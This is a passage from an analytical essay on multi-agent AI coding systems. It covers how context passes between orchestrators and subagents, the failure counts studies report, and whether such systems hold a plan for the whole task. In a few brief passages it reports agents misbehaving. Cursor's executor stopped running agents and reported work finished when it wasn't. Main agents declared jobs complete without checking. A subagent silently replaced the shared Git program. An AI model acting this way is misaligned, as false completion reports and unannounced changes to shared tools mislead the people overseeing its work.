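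Anthropic makes an exception for agents that check finished work. A checker can run tests and compare a program with its requirements without knowing how the programmer developed it. Its typical failure is to run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success, so Anthropic tells developers to require the full set. The same guide lists code review among the roles that suffer from separation, because a reviewer has not seen the exploration that led to the code, although Cognition found that this lack of context could be useful.

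### Cognition's reviewer and its "smart friend"

In *Multi-Agents*, his April 2026 post, Yan still objected to agents that write in parallel and reported that such systems continued to have little real use. But he no longer advised against multi-agent systems in general. Models had become better at using tools and at summarising their context for others, and Cognition had found designs that worked in its products. Those designs follow the single-writer rule, which he states as "writes stay single-threaded".

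One of these designs pairs Devin with Devin Review, an agent that checks its code. Devin submits its work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes to be checked before they are added to the program. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request written by Devin. Cognition classes about 58 per cent of all the bugs the reviewer finds as severe, including logic errors, unhandled cases and security weaknesses. Devin fixes the bugs and the reviewer checks again, often for several rounds, before a person opens the pull request.

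Yan says code review works best when the coding agent and the reviewer share no context beforehand. This seems to contradict his 2025 advice that agents should share full traces. One reason he gives is that output quality declines as the context grows. By the time Devin submits its code, it may have worked for hours and filled its context with files, commands and abandoned ideas. The reviewer avoids this problem because it starts with only the changes and reads whatever else it needs.

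The other reason would apply even if models handled long contexts perfectly. Without the user's instructions, the reviewer has to work out what the code does by reading it, and can question anything that looks wrong. Suppose a user has asked for a login system that stores passwords insecurely. Devin has read the request and may treat the insecure storage as a requirement, but the reviewer sees only the code and reports the problem. *SwarmResearch* (2026), a system for open-ended programming problems, uses fresh contexts for a similar purpose. Some of its search agents start with the existing code but none of the conversation behind it, so that they are less influenced by earlier ideas and more likely to try a different approach.

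The reviewer's lack of context also has a drawback, because the reviewer cannot tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. The user in the example might be building a demonstration of how password theft works. Cognition handles this by returning the findings to Devin, which has the instructions and earlier decisions in its context and chooses which of the reported bugs to fix. Without that step, Yan says, the agents could get stuck in a loop, disobey the user or do work that nobody asked for. Devin therefore applies the missing context after the reviewer has formed an independent view. This partly reconciles Cognition's experience with Anthropic's warning, because the agent that acts on the review is the one that wrote the code.

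The other design gives the helper as much context as possible. A cheaper, faster model does the work and can consult a stronger model, its "smart friend", when it gets stuck. Cognition first tried this with its own SWE-1.5 as the working model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the friend. The working model has to decide when to ask, what to ask and what background to supply, which weaker models do badly. When it is stuck, it may not know which detail explains its difficulty. Yan therefore recommends sending the friend the entire context and asking a broad question, such as "what should I do?"

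Even a complete copy of the working model's context contains only what that model has read. If the working model never opened an important file, the friend cannot know what is in it, and by default tends to invent an explanation. Cognition found it better for the friend to tell the working model to read the file and come back. Cognition also encourages the friend to comment on problems that the working model did not ask about.

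The reviewer needs less context than the friend does. The reviewer can find most of what it needs in the code, and Devin's account of the code might lead it to accept Devin's mistakes. The friend has to advise on the next step of an unfinished job, so it needs to know what the user wants and what has already failed. Much of that information exists only in the working model's context.

The original pairing did not work well because SWE-1.5 was too weak to detect when it needed the other model's help. Its successor, SWE-1.6, did better but still fell short of what Cognition wanted. Yan reports clear gains only when both models were strong. In that setup, Claude and GPT models consulted each other based on which was better at tasks such as debugging or writing tests.

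All of this evidence comes from a company describing its own product. Yan gives no figures for the smart friend's gains. For the reviewer, he publishes neither the number of false alarms nor results from a version that shared Devin's context, so readers cannot check how much the clean start contributes. The two bugs per pull request might partly result from a second look at the code, which Devin could also have taken after clearing its own context. The figures do show that review by the same model found faults that the first pass had missed.

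### No context, full context and selected context

*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the amount of context by keeping the agents the same and changing only what the orchestrator passed to them. In this system, the orchestrator never acts directly and creates a new subagent for each part of a task. The test used 50 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that may require searching the web or working with files.

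In one version, each subagent received only its instruction. In another, it inherited the orchestrator's full context. In the third, the system's normal design, the orchestrator selected and condensed whatever seemed relevant to the subtask. The model, tools and standing instructions were the same in all three. The published averages are 86 per cent with no context, 84 per cent with full context and 96 per cent with selected context.

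Ruan and colleagues argue that subagents given only an instruction lack clues from earlier steps, while subagents given the full context have to find those clues among irrelevant material. Giving subagents only the relevant parts of that context avoids both problems.

The scores are less reliable than they look, because two of the three published averages appear not to match the results for GAIA's three levels of difficulty. Ruan and colleagues report those results as percentages, which fit a sample of 19, 27 and 4 tasks. If those were the sample sizes, the subagents with no context and those with full context each solved 42 of the 50 tasks (84 per cent), and those with selected context solved 46 (92 per cent).

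A lead of four tasks out of 50 is also small. Even if the selected-context version solved every task that the full-context version solved, plus four more, two equally good versions that differed on four tasks would show a split that one-sided one time in eight. If each version also solved some tasks that the other missed, the evidence for a real difference would be weaker still. The no-context and full-context versions tied.

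Selecting context is also harder for the orchestrator than sending everything or nothing, because it has to predict what the subagent will need before the subagent has started. This prediction went wrong in the brief for icecream, which left out the list of exports. SWE-1.5 failed at a similar judgement when it had to decide what to ask the stronger model. With a capable orchestrator, a selected context may well be the best of the three, but the advantage depends on the orchestrator recognising which parts of its own context the subagent will need.

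## How often lost context is the cause of failure

An orchestrator can choose the wrong context for a subagent, as Kimi Code's did when it left the list of exports out of the icecream brief. One case does not show how common this mistake is. Several research groups have counted failures in multi-agent systems, but their figures for lost context range from under 1 per cent to over 50 per cent, mostly because the groups count different things.

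### The first counts

The best-known early count is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that expert annotators studied 150 tasks in five open-source frameworks for the first version and identified fourteen kinds of failure. The later version covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model labelled the full set. MAST groups the fourteen kinds under system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result.

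Misalignment between agents is a large category of failure, but much of it has little to do with lost context. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study in which this sort of miscoordination accounted for about one failure in three. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) classified its own agents' failures with MAST and put misalignment at 32.3 per cent. Of that, 13.2 points were agents whose actions contradicted their stated reasoning and 7.4 points were agents that drifted away from the task, both of which an agent working alone can do. Information withholding, which *LumiMAS* (2025) describes as a failure to share critical data across agents, came to only 0.8 per cent. Even if restarted conversations (2.2 per cent) and failures to ask for clarification (6.8 per cent) also count as missing information, the total is just under 10 per cent.

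Those rates describe one group's agents. MAST also covered systems such as ChatDev, which give agents predefined roles. Orchestrators in current programming tools instead decide during a job whether to start subagents and what to tell them. And we can't tell from a list of failures in multi-agent runs which tasks a single agent would have failed too.

### The same tasks with and without subagents

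Li and colleagues dealt with that last problem by running every task once with subagents available and once with them switched off. They tested three products this way on 354 programming tasks, for a total of 2,124 runs: Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, Kimi Code running Kimi K3, and Codex running GPT-5.4. The model, instructions, environment and time limit were the same in both conditions. When subagents were available, the main agent decided whether and when to use them.

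The 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified were short repairs to existing software. The other 254 were much longer. In RepoZero, the agents had to rebuild existing code in another programming language, and in NL2Repo, they had to build a whole repository from a written specification. In ProgramBench, they had to recreate a command-line program from its documentation and a working copy whose code they could not read. In LoopsBench, they had to work through a series of development steps that depended on one another. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each product solved completely, first with subagents and then without.

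| Benchmark | Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 71.0 / 71.0 | 59.0 / 83.0 | 59.0 / 77.0 |
| RepoZero | 150 | 40.7 / 40.0 | 26.7 / 42.7 | 38.7 / 37.3 |
| NL2Repo | 26 | 57.7 / 34.6 | 65.4 / 57.7 | 46.2 / 57.7 |
| ProgramBench | 50 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| LoopsBench | 28 | 25.0 / 21.4 | 21.4 / 7.1 | 25.0 / 25.0 |

Claude Code has both the largest loss on the short repairs in SWE-bench Verified and the largest gain on LoopsBench, but the evidence for the loss is stronger. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 5 tasks only with subagents and 29 only without them. If subagents made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 times in 100,000. On LoopsBench, its score rose from 7.1 to 21.4 per cent with subagents, but that is a rise from 2 tasks to 6. It still solved both tasks it had solved alone, but if subagents made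 no difference, a four-to-nothing split in either direction would occur one time in eight.

Li and colleagues report this kind of test, called McNemar's test, only for the five benchmarks combined. Claude Code solved 164 of the 354 tasks without subagents and 122 with them, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.0000005 after correction for testing three products). Kimi Code's drop from 155 to 136 is also statistically significant (p ≈ 0.013), but Codex's rise from 146 to 154 is not (p ≈ 0.23). The study therefore gives firm evidence that subagents hurt Claude Code and Kimi Code on this mix of tasks, but not that they helped Codex.

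The effect on partial progress does seem to depend on the size of the job. Averaged over the three products, the share of tests passed was 8.3 points lower with subagents on RepoZero, about the same on NL2Repo, 1.2 points higher on ProgramBench and 4.3 points higher on LoopsBench. This order also ranks the benchmarks from least to most code required. The trend rests on only four benchmarks, with one run per product, task and setting, but it has a plausible explanation. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) reports that on tasks whose steps depend little on one another, single agents more often stop before the work is finished because they lose track of it as their context grows. It also reports that on heavily sequential tasks, groups of agents more often end up waiting on each other in a circle.

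Subagents also increased token use, by a factor of 3.31 in Codex and 1.41 in Claude Code. For each task it solved, Codex used 24.1 million tokens with subagents and 7.7 million without. Codex was the only product that solved more tasks with subagents, but it also had the largest increase in tokens, so the extra work may explain its small gain just as well as separate contexts do. Working in parallel did not save time on average either. Mean running time rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark, and among cases solved both ways, the run with subagents finished first only 28 per cent of the time.

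### Reading the 1,062 runs

To find out why, Li and colleagues had annotators read the complete trace of every run in which subagents were available, alongside the same product's run on the same task without subagents. Two annotators labelled each run independently, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They found 804 coordination faults in total, with at least one in 650 of the 1,062 runs.

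| Kind of fault | Number | Share of all faults |
|---|---|---|
| Division of the work | 229 | 28.5% |
| Timing and supervision | 233 | 29.0% |
| Global context | 75 | 9.3% |
| Concurrent writes | 213 | 26.5% |
| Contaminated shared environment | 54 | 6.7% |

More than half of the faults concern how the main agent divided the work or managed it afterwards. When Kimi Code rebuilt a package called verifiers, it assigned five subagents to parsers, utilities, documentation, example environments and a mock client, but none to the core module. One subagent later reported that it could not run a full test because the core classes did not exist. The package passed none of its official tests. The main agent had the specification in its context, so the omission was a planning mistake.

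On another task, rebuilding a log highlighter called tailspin, Kimi Code sent 17 subagents to investigate how the original behaved and assigned none of them to write it. The main agent waited for their reports, started planning, and ran out of time with 0 of 785 tests passed. Claude Code failed similarly on the same program. Its main agent began writing the code, but a workflow kept starting investigators and critics until the deadline, and the result would not build.

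In 23 of the 75 context faults, a subagent's brief lacked a requirement, as in icecream. Only 5 were missing agreements about an interface, such as whether a permission in python-fsutil was a number or text. In another 25, a main agent restarted a failed subagent without passing on the previous attempt's findings. Claude Code did this four times in a row while translating part of Clipper, a C library, into Rust. Each replacement got the same brief, reread the same source code and repeated the same experiments. At the deadline, the project contained a configuration file but no program.

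Context fragmentation requires that one agent lack information another agent has, and 21 of the other context faults do not fit that definition. In 18 of them, the main agent declared the job finished without checking everything. For example, it declared the translation of a package called bidict complete despite having information that its version simplified the error output. In the other 3, the information arrived, but the handoff contained too much text to be useful. Excluding these 21 leaves 54 context faults, or 6.7 per cent of the total.

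The annotators recorded coordination faults whether or not they did harm, so none of these percentages is a share of failed tasks. The icecream package passed all its tests despite the incomplete brief. In a run recorded as a supervision fault, Claude Code had already finished a program that passed all 39 official tests, then spent the last minutes waiting for a subagent it no longer needed. A failed task may also have no coordination fault. Li and colleagues don't break the faults down by benchmark, so their count cannot explain the largest loss in the study, Claude Code's 24 points on SWE-bench Verified.

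*An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) identified a root cause for each of 1,440 failed checks on finished software that teams of agents had written from scratch. Missing features and incomplete logic accounted for 56 per cent. Another 11 per cent were cascades, in which one agent broke an agreed interface and caused another agent's correct work to fail. Even the cascade figure doesn't measure lost context, because an agent can break an interface through an ordinary programming error, and one broken interface can cause many checks to fail.

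Counts based on traces probably miss some lost context too. An annotator can easily spot an overwritten file, but can spot a missing fact only by noticing that another agent had it, or when something breaks, as the tests did in python-fsutil. Mediratta and colleagues found far more interface problems in their paired agents, but they had chosen tasks that would reveal them. A main agent that divides the work itself can keep closely connected parts together, or write the shared code first.

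### Whether an overwritten file is lost context

Counting concurrent writes as context faults would change the result more than any of these corrections. Li and colleagues class the 213 concurrent writes separately. Adding them to the 75 context faults would raise the share from about 9 per cent to about 36 per cent (288 of 804).

The Clipper task supports the larger figure. When Codex worked on it, the main agent wrote and built the main program file and several supporting modules. A subagent then replaced the program file and the project's configuration with versions that used a different layout. Neither agent knew about the other's layout. Giving each agent its own copy of the files would have protected the main agent's version only until the copies were merged, when somebody would still have had to choose between the two incompatible layouts.

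The case against counting this as lost context is that the main agent's files were in a directory both agents could read, so the subagent could have checked them before writing. Li and colleagues compare these faults to data races, in which two parts of a program change the same data at once. Programmers prevent data races with locks and separate copies, without giving each part information about the whole program. Concurrent writes also require a place that several agents can write to, so counting them all as lost context wrongly attributes to isolation some of the damage caused by sharing.

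The larger figure also has no clear limit on which cases to include. If an overwritten file counts because one agent didn't know what another was doing, the 54 cases of a contaminated environment should count as well. In one of these, a subagent replaced the Git program that the whole system used, and later checks ran the altered version without any warning. Including all 54 would bring the share to about 43 per cent. A slightly looser definition could also include cases in which the main agent waited for subagents whose progress it could not see.

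A better test is whether separate copies of the files would have prevented the conflict. They would have helped the two agents that shared a temporary folder, but would not have prevented the layout clash in Clipper. The published labels describe what happened to the files, such as the 120 cases of an agent overwriting a deliverable, but not how many conflicts separate copies would have prevented. The 36 per cent is therefore best read as a high estimate for context faults and write conflicts combined, and the 6.7 per cent as a low one.

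Some faults have more than one cause. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a study of agents that deliberate over several rounds, therefore allows several labels per failure. Li and colleagues also allowed several labels per run, but they assigned each labelled fault to only one category.

The mix of faults also depends on the product. Concurrent writes make up 62.9 per cent of the faults in Codex, whose main agent keeps working while its subagents run. In Claude Code, the largest group, at 39.8 per cent, comes from launching too many subagents or giving one subagent too much to do. A percentage pooled across three products therefore depends on which three the researchers chose.

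### What a time limit does to the count

Two of the most common faults occurred only because time ran out. In 154 cases, the main agent started so many subagents that they used up the time or resources needed for essential work. In 128, subagents stopped before they had finished. Together these make up 35 per cent of all faults.

Kimi Code's attempt to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences, shows how this happens. The main agent did several things that Yan would have approved of. It first wrote the shared code itself, including the part that reads sequence files. Then, 17.5 minutes into a 40-minute job, it assigned 22 commands to 20 subagents, giving each the relevant source files, the shared interface and instructions to compare its results with the original program. But it assumed that subagents could run for two hours, and it waited for all of them. When the time ran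 out, two had reported back and five more had saved their code without reporting. The main agent never got to combining the parts, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

Excluding the 282 faults in those two groups, the 75 context faults make up 14 per cent of the remainder, and context faults and concurrent writes together make up 55 per cent. But preventing those 282 faults would also have changed other results. A time limit can hide context faults as well as cause timing faults, because some runs end before the main agent combines the parts. With more time, the main agent on seqtk would have combined the commands and found out whether they fitted, and it might have discovered mismatches of the kind found in python-fsutil.

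Missing context can also use up the time available for a task. The Clipper subagents that started over four times had lost the findings of their earlier attempts, and the visible failure was a missed deadline.

On ProgramBench, the time limit seems to have cut off most runs of Claude Code and Kimi Code. They averaged between 38.7 and 40.1 minutes per task, with or without subagents, and passed fewer than 2 per cent of the tests. Codex averaged about 24 minutes and passed more than half. The study has no runs with a longer limit, so it is unknown which faults would remain if the products had more time.

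### How well models decide who needs what

Incomplete briefs account for a small share of the failures that Li and colleagues counted, but models often make mistakes in briefing when researchers test that skill by itself. *PerspectiveGap* gives a model a list of two to six roles, such as coder and reviewer, and 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. The model has to give each role every piece it needs for its job and no others. It does this once by listing the pieces for each role and once by writing the briefs. One piece is always a distractor, such as advice on formatting prompts, which is useful to the model writing the briefs but not to the agents receiving them.

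The 33 models got everything right in an average of only 17.2 per cent of attempts. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 62.0 per cent, ahead of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at 35.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, a strong programming model, scored 13.9 per cent. These scores understate the quality of the briefs, because one misplaced piece fails the whole attempt. When Opus 4.8 listed the pieces, it gave the roles 95.3 per cent of what they needed but got the full assignment right only 17.7 per cent of the time.

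Much of the error also comes from giving agents too much context. On the listing task, models gave an average of 2.2 pieces of information per scenario to roles that were not supposed to have them. The benchmark penalizes this as heavily as an omission, and a model that followed Yan's 2025 advice and gave everything to everyone would score zero. Extra information doesn't deprive an agent of context, but it can do harm, for instance when a coder receives the private tests that a reviewer will use and writes code only to pass them.

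Omissions matter more for lost context, and the models most often made mistakes with background that several roles share. They left it out for 12 to 39 per cent of the roles that did the work and 17 to 45 per cent of the roles that reviewed it, depending on how the scenario arranged the roles. In Yan's example, the missing shared background was that both subagents were building the same game. However, the researchers decided what each role needs, and practice can differ. Cognition, for example, deliberately withholds the user's instructions from its code reviewer.

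A model can correctly identify what a role needs and still leave it out of the brief. Claude Sonnet 5 matched 94.4 per cent of the necessary pieces to the right roles, but its briefs contained only 57.6 per cent of them. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which checks for distinctive phrases and can count a good paraphrase as an omission. *PerspectiveGap* also cannot show how many omissions would have damaged the work, because no subagents act on the briefs. A subagent that can open files may find the missing piece itself.

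### Lost on the way, or never obtained

*AppSci-Bench* tracks information from a simulated business user to the finished product. A model builds an AI agent for the user, who gives a broad description and reveals details only when asked. In the researchers' own setup, an orchestrator interviews the user and a coding subagent writes the program. The subagent sees only what the orchestrator writes in two text fields, and each call starts a new conversation, though saved files remain.

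In one build, Claude Opus 4.8 had to produce an agent that checks contracts for breaches of company policy. The orchestrator's instructions said each contract would arrive in a field called file_data, but its brief to the subagent mentioned optional files and said the text was whatever was in the input. The subagent guessed at the field name and wrote code that looked for content, data or b64. As a result, the finished agent never read the contracts. It scored 0.37 out of 1, while another build, whose brief mentioned decoding the file data, scored 0.50.

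The researchers checked 292 builds for missing field names of this kind and found 54 failures. Of these, 29 were hand-off losses, 19 involved a name that no agent had obtained from the user, and 6 were the subagent's own mistakes. Lost context thus caused 54 per cent of these failures, against 9.3 per cent of the faults in the study by Li and colleagues. The two figures are compatible because a field name is an exact detail that must be kept when a message is paraphrased, whereas the larger study counted everything that can go wrong when agents work together. Hand-off losses occurred in 10 per cent of all builds.

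Of the 29 losses, 24 came from the contract-checking task, whose specification had no separate description of the interface. On that task, builds that lost the name scored 0.18 on average, and the others scored 0.44. The missing name doesn't account for all of that difference, because weaker models lost it more often and would probably have scored lower anyway. The 10 per cent figure is a minimum for lost context of all kinds, because the researchers could search the code for a field name but had no comparable way to check whether a business rule or something the user had said got lost in a brief.

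Stronger models did better. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 did not lose the name in any of their 18 relevant builds, while GPT-OSS-120B, the worst of the seven, lost it in 8. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes a prediction by Cemri and colleagues that better base models would not be enough to remove the failures in MAST. For this one failure, a better model was enough. But Claude Code with Opus 5 and Kimi Code with Kimi K3 both did worse with subagents in the study by Li and colleagues, and Kimi K3 wrote the icecream brief. The two models may be reliable at passing on an exact name from their instructions but not at noticing every requirement in a long specification.

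Skill at writing briefs doesn't reliably prevent this loss either. GPT-5.5 leads *PerspectiveGap* by a wide margin, yet it lost the field name in 4 of its 18 builds, as often as Opus 4.8, which scored poorly on that benchmark. In *PerspectiveGap*, the model has all the information in front of it and must distribute it, while an orchestrator in *AppSci-Bench* has to remember a detail from its opening instructions after interviewing a user and exploring a company's systems. The researchers suspect that weaker handling of long contexts explains part of the loss. When GPT-5.5 and the two Opus models worked in Codex and Claude Code, where the agent that read the interface description could write the code itself, none of their programs failed to read an attachment.

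Sharing context between agents would not have helped in the 19 cases where no agent had the information. Across the benchmark, Opus 5 obtained 65 per cent of the requirements from the simulated user, the best result of any model, while people who tried the same tasks obtained 83 per cent. When the researchers put all the requirements into the task description, the scores of Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 rose by 7 to 20 points in all four comparisons. They did not test these gains for significance, but the gains suggest that much of the missing information never entered the system.

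Agents can also fail to ask for information that another agent has. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations and kept their documents private. This differs from an orchestrator with its own subagents, but the lead agents had a directory of the others and could message them. Many contacted nobody unless the task named the agent that held a missing document. In an antitrust case, a lead agent reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it, but it had never messaged the agent in the directory that had the report.

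## Where the plan for the whole task is held

Kimi Code's main agent ran out of time before it could combine the parts of seqtk, but it had a plan for the whole program. Lost context can spoil such a plan without removing it, so counting coordination faults can't settle whether a system plans as a whole. Settling that requires knowing whether anything in the system represents the whole task and keeps directing the parts.

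### The marks of a system-level plan

A system-level plan is defined by an overall goal and steps assigned to different parts of the system. Both should be visible in a trace, the goal in an agent's reasoning or a file, and the steps in tasks or briefs. Even Yan's Flappy Bird example meets this definition, since the orchestrator has the user's request for the game and gives the bird and the background to different subagents.

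A plan that keeps guiding the work also changes as subagents report back, so that one subagent's findings affect the tasks others receive later. It also outlasts any one agent's context. A new agent can take it over, or the same agent can continue with it after a summary has replaced most of what that agent had read. Anthropic's Research feature saved its lead agent's plan for this reason.

An observer who sees an orchestrator issue a second round of tasks after the first has reported cannot conclude that it revised its plan, because it may have fixed both rounds at the start. An orchestrator that revises its plan would have issued different second-round tasks if the reports had been different.

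Philosophical work on planning describes how a plan guides one person's decisions. In an example from *Planning theory of acting together*, someone plans to visit a sister in Boston next month. The plan prompts them to get an airline ticket, rules out a ticket to Paris, and lets them decide later how to get from the airport to the sister's house. A plan for a software project works similarly if it leads an orchestrator to create some tasks, reject others that don't fit, and postpone details until somebody knows more. A task list can guide a project in this way only if an agent consults it again after it is written.

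### What can pass for a system-level plan

Suppose a worker has to add one style property to a web browser. It may carefully plan to read the specification, find the right file, write the code and run the tests. But this plan covers only the worker's own part, and the worker assigns every step to itself, so even a detailed plan of this kind is not evidence of a plan for the whole browser.

Several agents may also hold a plan between them, with none holding all of it. *Planning for Collective Agency* (Butterfill, 2016) discusses a condition that helps to identify such cases, which is that the agents' plans are interconnected. This means the plans concern one another as well as the agents' surroundings and goals. If one agent designs a browser's page layout around another's plan for reading style sheets, and the other takes the layout plan into account, the two plans may together guide the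 whole task. Without that connection, they are two local plans, even if the results happen to fit together.

An orderly result may not need a plan. Lin, an engineer at Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, explains in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that ants and termites coordinate through stigmergy, in which each insect changes its surroundings and those changes affect what the next one does. He saw something similar when his agents built a web browser. He let them submit code with small errors, and agents that came across the errors soon fixed them. The error rate stayed small and steady, though Lin describes no agent assigned to manage it.

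### Cursor's first role-based designs

The browser, FastRender, was a research project rather than a product for users. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes the designs he tried. He first asked a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan of a browser engine, then repeatedly told it to keep going. The agent lost track of what it was doing and often declared success far too early.

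Lin next had the agent map out the main pieces of work and their dependencies, and he started agents on the pieces by hand. The agents did more work, but the results were not much better, because they could neither communicate nor give feedback on the project as a whole. This system had a goal and assignments, but nothing the agents learned could change the plan. Lin then tried having agents of equal rank coordinate through a shared file, but none took responsibility for the whole project. After that, he gave the agents separate roles.

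A planner worked out the approach and listed what the agents had to deliver. It passed this plan to an executor, which was solely responsible for completing it and could create tasks for workers. When the executor finished, a judge decided whether the work was complete and whether to run another round. Lin says this design resolved many of the coordination problems because the workers could concentrate on narrow tasks while one agent oversaw the rest.

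The plan now existed outside the agent that carried it out, but it could hardly change during a round because the planner had finished before the workers discovered anything. When new problems came up, some agents went on in unhelpful directions until the next round began. Each round also took as long as its slowest worker. Lin gives these two problems as his reasons for replacing the design.

### One executor with too many jobs

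In the next version, Lin's team removed the separate planner and had the executor both plan and create tasks. Because the same agent did both, it did not have to write the plan down or wait for every worker before moving on, and it could change the plan at any time. But the plan now depended on the context of one very busy agent.

To guard against drift, the team told agents to rewrite their notes frequently instead of adding to them, had them summarise their contexts when these filled up, and put reminders to reflect and stay aligned into their standing instructions. It also encouraged agents to question their assumptions. The team dropped the judge because agents were reasonably good at following instructions to completion.

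The executor then began to sleep at random, stop agents that were running, do the work itself, and report that it was finished when it wasn't. It also would not create more than a few narrow tasks. Lin's explanation is that the executor had too much to do at once: planning, exploring the code, research, creating tasks, checking on workers, reviewing, editing, merging, and judging whether the work was done.

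That is plausible, although Lin reports no run in which he took these jobs away one at a time. If he is right, missing information was not the main problem. The executor was better placed than any worker to see the whole project and still planned badly, so giving an agent a view of the whole does not guarantee a good plan.

### Recursive planners and workers that see only their tasks

In the design Lin settled on, a root planner owns the entire scope of the user's instructions. It examines the current state of the project and creates specific tasks, but writes no code. When its area is large enough to divide, it starts subplanners, which each take full responsibility for one slice and can divide it again. Workers pick up the tasks, and each works on its own copy of the code without communicating with other workers or planners. Lin describes the workers as "unaware of the larger system".

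The root planner also has no information about which worker has picked up a task, or whether any has. It gets an account of the work when the worker finishes and writes a handoff, which the software delivers to the planner that requested the task. The handoff covers what the worker did, its concerns, its findings and any departures from the instructions. A planner that had treated its work as done can then fetch the latest code and create more tasks.

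A worker assigned to speed up the display of long pages might find that most of the delay comes from the font code. It can report this in its handoff without knowing who is responsible for fonts or how they fit into the project. The planner can then create a task for the font code or pass the finding up to a planner with a wider view, and the first worker never learns whether anyone acted on it.

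This design shows fairly clear signs of a system-level plan. The root planner represents the goal, distributes the work and receives reports that can change what it does next. Revision is clearer in a second Cursor project, which used a multi-agent system to speed up code for 235 problems on graphics chips. Its planner redistributed the work among the workers according to measured performance.

The browser project was so large that its plan is very unlikely to have stayed in one unbroken context. Over one week the system made about 10 million tool calls, an average of more than 16 a second. At its peak it made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of code changes) an hour. In an interview published by Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin said about 2,000 agents worked at once at the peak, and recalled "thousands" of commits an hour. Willison notes that the whole project had nearly 30,000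 commits. If all of them had been made in that one week, the average would have been under 180 an hour, so even the figure of 1,000 an hour can only describe a busy period.

Lin does not say where the root planner's plan went when the planner's context filled up. It could have survived in the automatic summaries, the planner's notes or the code. The software also kept a task list outside any agent's context. A screenshot in Willison's article shows one run after almost 46 hours, with 9 planners, 111 tasks in progress and 232 finished. The list records what the planners assigned, but not necessarily their reasons for assigning it.

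It is also unclear how quickly the plan changed during the browser run. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, published in January 2026 soon after the run, Lin describes planners, subplanners and workers, with a judge at the end of each cycle and a fresh start for the next. He lists waking planners when their tasks finish as a future improvement. His later post presents the continuous handoffs and the figures for the week-long run as parts of one system. If the January description fits that run better, the planners revised the plan from one cycle to the next, and workers began sending them findings continuously at a later stage.

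### Gaps in the browser's plan

The run in Willison's screenshot dealt only with CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, so its root planner was not in charge of the whole browser. To use more agents, Lin's team had split the browser into several streams of work, each with its own instructions, software and machine. Each machine ran about 300 agents, so 2,000 agents would have needed six or seven machines.

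Each root planner therefore owned one whole stream, but people had divided the browser into those streams. The team could stop a run but not redirect it, though they did change the instructions between runs. After earlier agents relied on existing code for parts they were supposed to write themselves, the team banned certain libraries in a later set of instructions. The agents had a system-level plan for CSS, but Lin and his colleagues held part of the plan for the whole browser.

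There were also gaps lower in the tree. Lin's post on the later swarm describes "split-brain design", in which two planners, unaware of each other, build the same thing in different ways in different parts of the code. A subplanner's work connects to its parent's plan through the slice it receives and the reports it sends back, but nothing in the older design connected it directly to a subplanner in another branch. In Butterfill's terms, a subplanner's plan was interconnected with its parent's plan but not with the plans in other branches.

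The drawback became clear when Lin's team gave the older system another job, rebuilding the database program SQLite from its manual. With Grok 4.5 as both planner and worker, the agents made 68,000 commits in less than two hours and ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which occur when changes to the same code clash. They divided the program into 54 packages, including three separate ones for SQL, the language of database queries. A redesigned system using the same model had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and settled early on nine packages.

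One of the changes required planners to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches settled the same question. But the team also changed how agents recorded decisions, resolved conflicts and stored code, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from better planning. Still, it shows that a high commit count is poor evidence of a good plan. Lin suggests that most of the older system's commits were busywork, which is a reason for caution about the browser's 1,000 commits an hour too.

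The browser's quality is also in dispute. emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) objected that Cursor's announcement gave no working commit, no build instructions and no reproducible demo. A week later, Willison published the interview in which Lin showed FastRender loading GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, somewhat slowly and with JavaScript switched off. A poor browser would not prove that there was no plan, because the plan could have been bad. Lin reports that an early version settled on a design that could not grow into a full browser, and he blames his own instructions.

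### Cognition's managers

Cognition arranges its agents in a similar way but lets the orchestrator see much more of the subagents' work. Its *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes a manager that divides a large task, gives each piece to another copy of Devin, resolves conflicts and compiles the results. Each copy has its own virtual machine and starts with a clean context. The manager can read a copy's full trace, correct the copy in the middle of a task or shut it down. It can also schedule messages reminding itself to check on the work.

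With these tools a manager could hold and revise a plan for the whole task, but Yan reports that making the system feel coherent took more work than Cognition expected. Managers gave children instructions that were too prescriptive, which he attributes to training on small-scale delegation. This was harmful when the manager did not know the code well. For example, if a manager has never read the login code but dictates which functions to change, it makes decisions it could leave to the child, which has the files open and could make them better.

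Managers also assumed that their children shared their state. Cognition's *Dynamic Workflows*, a guide to a related feature, explains that a child on a separate machine cannot see the files in the session that started it, so agents have to pass code through shared branches of the repository. If a manager wrote a function and told a child to call it without first sharing the code, the child would not find it. The manager's plan would cover the whole task but rely on a false assumption about what the child can see.

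The children also did not, by default, send the manager messages to pass on to their siblings. Yan says this was because their training had never required it. Suppose one child is updating a billing program and discovers that customer numbers can contain letters. If it adjusts its own code and reports success, the manager has no reason to warn the child working on invoices. The manager could find the discovery in the first child's trace, but only if it looked there and saw why it mattered.

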